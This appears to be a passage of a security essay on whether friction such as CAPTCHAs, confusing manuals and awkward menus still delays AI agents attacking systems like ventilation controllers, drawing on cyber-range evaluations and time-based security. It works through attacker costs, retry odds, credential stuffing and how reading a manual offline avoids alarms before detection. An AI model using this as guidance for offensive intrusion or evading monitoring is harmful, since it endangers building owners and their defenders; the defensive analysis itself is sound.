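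Old friction can still stop an agent with few resources. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces a message from a sender claiming to be an AI agent with a small server and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said its instructions forbade it to forge documents or defeat identity checks. It reported that CAPTCHAs, address reputation, account age and slow payments had blocked it, and that in twenty hours it never reached an identity check. Nobody has verified who wrote the message, though Schneier thought it read like AI text. If the message is genuine, researchers' success against CAPTCHAs did not help this agent, but a criminal's agent might have had more money and fewer rules.

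The newer checks require less effort from visitors but more information about them. Typing a distorted word reveals almost nothing about a person, while a score based on cookies requires a company to track people's browsing. Someone who regularly deletes cookies for privacy may look more like a bot.

### Ten million pages or one

A scraper that recovers 1.58% of a site's images has failed because it needs a large collection, but an intruder may need only one maintenance note. If that note is among the 1.58% recovered, the defense has failed completely. Average success rates against scrapers are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular secret is safe.

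Retries also favor the intruder. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved 70.5% of the puzzles on the first try. With five tries at the same puzzle, it solved 86%, since some puzzles defeated it repeatedly. But many sites show a new puzzle after each failure. If each new puzzle were a random choice from the same set, the chance of passing at least one of five would be

1 − (1 − 0.705)^5 ≈ 99.8%

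Allowing only one try would stop the model about 30% of the time, but would also turn away about 6% of people.

The record of CAPTCHAs applies more directly to intruders who need many attempts. In one common attack, intruders try passwords leaked from one website on another, hoping that some people reused them. Halligan, a CAPTCHA-solving system from 2025, cost $2.40 per hundred solutions, according to Salman and Bicakci. If every login attempt required a solution, trying a million leaked passwords would cost $24,000, and most of them wouldn't work. An intruder who already has the right password for one ventilation controller would pay 2.4 cents.

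## How fast does the delay shrink, and when is it still worth having?

Defenders may need to replace obstacles to AI agents more often than they replaced CAPTCHAs, because a new model can make each attempt cheaper and more likely to succeed.

### What the attacker pays

As before, if attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is c/p, where c is the cost of an attempt and p is its chance of success. Suppose an agent gets into an ordinary ventilation controller half the time, at $2 per attempt. On another controller, bad documentation multiplies the cost of an attempt by five and cuts the success rate to 20%. Later, a new model costs a tenth as much per token and succeeds on the badly documented controller 45% of the time.

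| Model and target | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no friction | $2 | 50% | $4 |
| Old model, friction | $10 | 20% | $50 |
| New model, friction | $1 | 45% | $2.22 |

The friction makes the attack 12.5 times as expensive for the old model, but an attack with the new model costs less, even with the friction, than one with the old model did without it. Most of the drop in cost comes from cheaper tokens. The lower token price alone would cut the average cost to $5, and the higher success rate alone would cut it to $22.22.

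The new model would also do better against the ordinary controller. If it succeeded there 90% of the time, a success would cost about 22 cents, so the friction would still make the attack ten times as expensive. That matters to a criminal who could attack any of a thousand other controllers instead. But a criminal who wants this one and expects to make $20 from it would have given up when a success cost $50, and has no reason to now that it costs $2.22.

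A better harness can lower the cost without a new model. The formula uses the average cost of all attempts, so ending failures early reduces the cost per success. In Elastic's experiment, a supervising model stopped attempts that seemed stuck. If a supervisor ended each of the old model's failed attempts after $3, a success would cost $22 on average instead of $50, because the attacker would pay for four short failures and one full attempt.

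### When attempts are not independent

A measured success rate of 20% can arise in very different ways. If every attempt on every controller has a 20% chance, an attacker who tries one controller five times gets in 67% of the time. But if the agent always gets into the one controller in five whose file format it can read, and never into the others, five attempts on a randomly chosen controller still succeed only 20% of the time. In that case, the average cost of getting in, $50, is wrong for every controller, because the readable ones cost $10 each and the agent can't get into the others however much the attacker spends.

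A more specific instruction helped where repetition did not in the tests that Lovin and Wallsten (2025) report in *From Simple to Impossible*, a study for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. They asked six models to download data from the US government's map of broadband coverage. When the instruction was to download "all the fiber data for Iowa", the models failed in all 150 runs, mostly because they took only the most recent release. Rerunning that instruction would have wasted money. But when a different task specified the dates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 downloaded the data for all three years in 25 runs out of 25.

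Attempts can also build on one another, as when Claude's notes from a failed session helped it with the WAGO controller. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening between two models at the research organization RAND. One model found and used what the other had already achieved on the same target, which saved time and money. If a defender cleans up badly after one intrusion, a second may therefore cost the attacker much less.

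A failed attempt can make the next one harder if the defender notices it. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. Without friction, the old model in the example has about a 9% chance of triggering the alarm before it succeeds. Friction raises that chance to 29%, because the model fails more often. For the new model, the chance with friction is 11%. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this risk, because it depends only on how often the agent fails.

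### One obstacle, two models

A direct test of how fast friction loses its effect would give an old model and a new one the same task, with and without the obstacle. Published experiments include only parts of this comparison.

Anthropic ran tests on nine cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. One imitated the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. With only a command line and standard security tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found its targets. It searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns jobs such as scanning a network into single commands, it copied 48 database files. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about a year later, succeeded without the toolkit in two of five trials.

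A success rate of two in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. It still suggests that a better model can replace some of what a toolkit provides, though the toolkit helped the older model without a year's wait. On five of the nine ranges, even Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

The toolkit removed the technical difficulty of carrying out an attack, but none of the obstacles a network's owner had left in place, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about long manuals. The network also had no active defenders, and Sonnet 4.5 got in through a well-documented flaw that it recognized immediately.

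#### A menu of states

In Lovin and Wallsten's simplest task, the agent had to open the broadband map's website, click the download button and fetch the latest fiber data for Iowa, which takes a person less than a minute. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed completely in 76% of runs, mostly because of a drop-down menu. It chose Iowa, then tried to scroll down the page without closing the menu, which changed the state to Louisiana. In most runs it repeated this mistake until it ran out of steps or stopped.

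Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed completely in only 4% of runs. The website, the instruction and the researchers' harness were the same, so the improvement came from the model. Each model had 25 runs:

| Claude Sonnet version | Date in the model's name | Downloaded the right file once, as asked | Got the right file at all | Failed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | October 2024 | 4% | 12% | 76% |
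| 3.7 | February 2025 | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | May 2025 | 76% | 76% | 24% |
| 4.5 | September 2025 | 72% | 96% | 4% |

Lovin and Wallsten counted a run as a complete success only if the agent downloaded the file once and then stopped. Version 3.7 usually downloaded it several times, so it scored no better than version 3.5. Extra downloads would matter little to an intruder who only wants the file. By that measure, the menu stopped protecting the file within four months, although version 4 then did somewhat worse.

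Of the tests discussed here, this one gives the best evidence about everyday friction. It shows how quickly models got better at handling one badly designed menu. It can't show how much of the original difficulty the menu caused, because there was no version of the page without the menu for comparison. No model completed either of the two harder tasks, but that result is probably out of date, since all the models tested date from October 2025 or earlier.

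#### Tests of general ability

Sperisen and colleagues retested a set of capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier RAND study. People in that study had up to eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. In the retest, Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

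These results measure general capability, because nobody added or removed an obstacle. The retest also changed two things at once, since newer models replaced the chatbots and an agent did the work that people had done before. Still, the change matters for obstacles that once stopped unskilled attackers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that hacking used to require skill, and that AI now gives people the ability without it. For example, an agent may be able to get a beginner through a confusing installation guide that stopped them in 2025.

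The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a much harder test on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

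GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One new version therefore made the attack 2.8 times as fast and cut its cost by about 60%. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol was more abrupt, because that model could not reach the target at any price AISI tried and its successor always reached it. A defender who had watched the older model fail would have had little warning. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

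*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team watched the network, though automatic protection software ran on its machines. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

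Zero Energy had no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in an old network, so it left out most incidental friction. That clutter might have slowed the agents, or it might have included a forgotten server that gave them an easier way in. The result is strong evidence that agents can find holes in barriers, but it doesn't measure how long a bloated wiki would delay them.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

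The example above assumed that token prices fell tenfold, but the price depends on which model the attacker needs. The median Zero Energy run cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token run on an easier range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. The newest and most capable model therefore cost more per token. Prices fall mainly for attackers who can use a cheaper model that has caught up.

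AISI compared two such models with the Claude models they had roughly caught up with. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The costs are averages for short cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Earlier closed model | Cost per task | Later open-weight model | Cost per task | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months |
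| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months |

Costs fell by about 60% in one pair and about 98% in the other, so a tenfold drop is well within the possible range. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but used other providers for its own tests, so an attacker might pay more or less.

The cheapest model performed unevenly across tasks. The easier range simulates a corporate attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On that range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, while GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Friction that lengthens an attack may therefore stop the cheapest models for a while, even when it no longer stops the expensive ones.

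Attackers already benefit from lower costs. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes this largely to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. The framework the agency sees most often is ARTEX, which Roh and colleagues used to test their decoys. The agency says none of the weaknesses the attacking agents exploit is new.

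Another way to follow the trend is to measure how long a task an agent can handle. Researchers usually express this as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Lovin and Wallsten cite an estimate from 2025 that this length doubles about every seven months. If friction multiplies the length of an attack by k, and the length that agents can handle doubles every M months, agents catch up after

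M × log₂ k months

For example, an obstacle that turns a two-hour job into an eight-hour one requires two doublings, so it would last about 14 months. To gain another 14 months, the defender would have to stretch the job to 32 hours. Each further 14 months quadruples the work for the attacker, and probably for the technicians too.

The formula probably overstates how long a manual would delay an agent, because it counts the hours a person would need and an agent can search 300 pages in moments. The seven-month figure also came from software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that models' abilities are getting harder to measure. The national security agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in 2026 that "cyber risk assumptions can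 become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in Schneier on Security). An organization that relies on friction would therefore have to test it against new models every few months.

### A race between the agent and the guards

A delay can be useful even if the agent would eventually succeed, provided that somebody stops it first. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, called this approach time-based security. It comes down to one inequality:

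P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the attacker needs to finish. D is how long the defender needs to detect the attack, and R is how long they need to respond. If P is greater than D + R, the response arrives before the damage.

Schwartau explains the idea with a jewelry store. An alarm goes off one second after robbers break the window, and the police arrive two minutes later, so D + R is 121 seconds. Ordinary glass provides no useful protection time, so the robbers have all 121 seconds to steal. Stronger glass would help the police catch them only if it held for more than 121 seconds, but glass that held for less would still reduce the time they had to steal.

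Suppose the company that looks after the ventilation controller takes 20 minutes to detect an intruder and 40 minutes to respond. An agent needs 30 minutes to take over the controller, or 75 minutes if it has to work out the settings from a confusing manual. The agent's successor is faster by the same ratio as GPT-6.2 Astra was on Zero Energy.

| Agent | P | D + R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, no friction | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Finishes 30 minutes before the response |
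| Old agent, friction | 75 minutes | 60 minutes | Defenders stop it with 15 minutes to spare |
| Successor, friction | 27 minutes | 60 minutes | Finishes 33 minutes before the response |

The friction works against the old agent, but only by a small margin. A successor 25% faster would need exactly 60 minutes, and any faster agent would win. Lower token prices don't affect the outcome unless the attacker spends the savings on more agents.

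An attacker who can run many agents needs only one of them to be fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median. The old agent's median might be 75 minutes, but if its times varied as much, the quickest of a dozen runs would take about 26 minutes. If a defender plans for the median, the same model can still succeed on a faster run.

Against the old agent, friction changes the result only for companies with a combined time between 30 and 75 minutes. Faster companies would win without it, and slower ones would lose even with it. Against the successor, the range is 11 to 27 minutes. As agents get faster, a company has to respond faster to benefit from the same obstacle.

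#### Two organizations under attack

Real response times vary widely. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes attacks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out on two organizations at their request, using human testers. The water organization's security team isolated three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the government organization, the testers reached sensitive systems and nobody responded effectively. Its software had raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them.

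If those times counted from the start of an intrusion, the water organization would have stopped the old agent even without friction. Its slowest response, 20 minutes, would be too late against the successor if the agent needed 11 minutes, but in time if a confusing manual stretched that to 27. For the government organization, D was effectively infinite, so neither an extra 45 minutes nor an extra week would have made a difference unless the agent gave up by itself.

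Even the water organization did not catch everything quickly. CISA's testers later started from a computer the organization had given them and reached business systems and cloud services before the defenders noticed them again, at a machine on the edge of the industrial network. An obstacle beyond that point would have been much more likely to help than one before it.

#### Delay before the alarm

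An obstacle's position matters because detection often depends on what intruders do rather than how long they have been there. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on the physical security of buildings, advises making the total delay equal to the guards' response time. It counts delay from when a sensor first detects the intruder, so a fence outside the range of every sensor adds nothing to the total.

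In the ventilation example, the agent might spend its extra 45 minutes reading a copy of the manual on the attacker's own computer, where the reading can't set off an alarm. The attack takes 75 minutes as planned, but the defenders detect it after 65 minutes instead of 20 and respond after 105. The agent finishes 30 minutes before the response, as it would have without the friction.

Friction is more useful when it forces an agent to do something that monitoring can detect. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AI agents looked for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. An agent that has to guess among forty badly labeled controllers could produce a similar series of failed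 attempts, but an agent reading a long manual may look like a technician doing routine work.

Some evidence suggests that agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on small tests of individual skills. Success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. If that pattern holds in real networks, detection will lose its value more slowly than confusing documentation will. However, a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

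Schwartau recommended faster detection and reaction rather than longer delays. He argued in Times Higher Education in 2000 that this would let defenders rely less on protection, which he considered impossible to measure. His advice suits friction particularly well, because a company can time its own response in a drill but cannot know how long friction will delay the next model.

### The defenders need page 212 too

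Friction can lengthen R as well as P. During an intrusion, somebody has to find the setting that cuts off remote access, and they may be looking for it in the same confusing manual. In the example, the friction gave the defenders a margin of 15 minutes, so the old agent wins if the friction also delays their response by more than that. An obstacle that slows the attacker by 45 minutes and the defenders by 20 still makes the building somewhat safer than it was, but less safe than its owner thinks.

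Friction costs the owner money even when nobody is attacking. If bad documentation adds ten minutes to each of 150 maintenance visits a year, and a technician costs $60 an hour, the owner pays an extra $1,500 a year. When tokens get cheaper, the owner still pays that amount, while the extra cost to an attacker falls from $46 per success with the old model to $2 with the new one. An audit also takes longer when the auditor has to work out what each setting does, and an auditor who runs out of time may miss a real weakness.

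Defenders' own AI tools have to read the same material. In AISI's exercise, one model found a previously unknown five-step way to reach other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. If friction raised that cost by the same factor of 12.5 as in the attacker's example, the search would still cost less than £1,875. Many organizations could afford this, but they would have less reason to repeat the search after every change to the system.

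People's time was a bigger expense than tokens. When AISI had models review its source code, the models reported many serious flaws that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. In some cases another part of the code already prevented the problem, and the model had not checked. Experienced engineers had to sort the real flaws from the rest, which made this the most labor-intensive of the three methods AISI tried. Deliberately confusing code or documentation would probably lead to more false reports and more sorting.

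Attackers can tolerate such mistakes more easily than defenders can. If an intruder's agent misreads a manual, the intruder can run it again, but if the building's own agent misreads it, the agent may switch off the ventilation. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Friction that hinders both sides equally could therefore increase the attackers' advantage.

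Defenders do have the advantage of being able to prepare. The owner could give technicians a clear summary of the controller and load it into the company's own AI tools. But if the summary is on the building's network, an intruder may find it and skip the manual. A printed copy beside the controller would be safer, and responders could still use it if an attack took the network down, but the company's AI tools could not.

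#### A delay that a faster model can't shorten

Some useful delays do not depend on how well an attacker reads. The controller could wait 60 minutes before applying any remote change to its access settings, however fast the agent works, and alert the company as soon as someone requests one. The company would then detect the request almost immediately, and because its response would still take 40 minutes, a technician could cancel the change with 20 minutes to spare.

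This works only if the delay is a barrier the agent cannot skip, like the time lock on a bank vault. Someone also has to act on the alert, since a change that nobody cancels takes effect after an hour. Remote technicians would have to wait too, but the company could let someone standing at the controller approve an urgent change by pressing a button.
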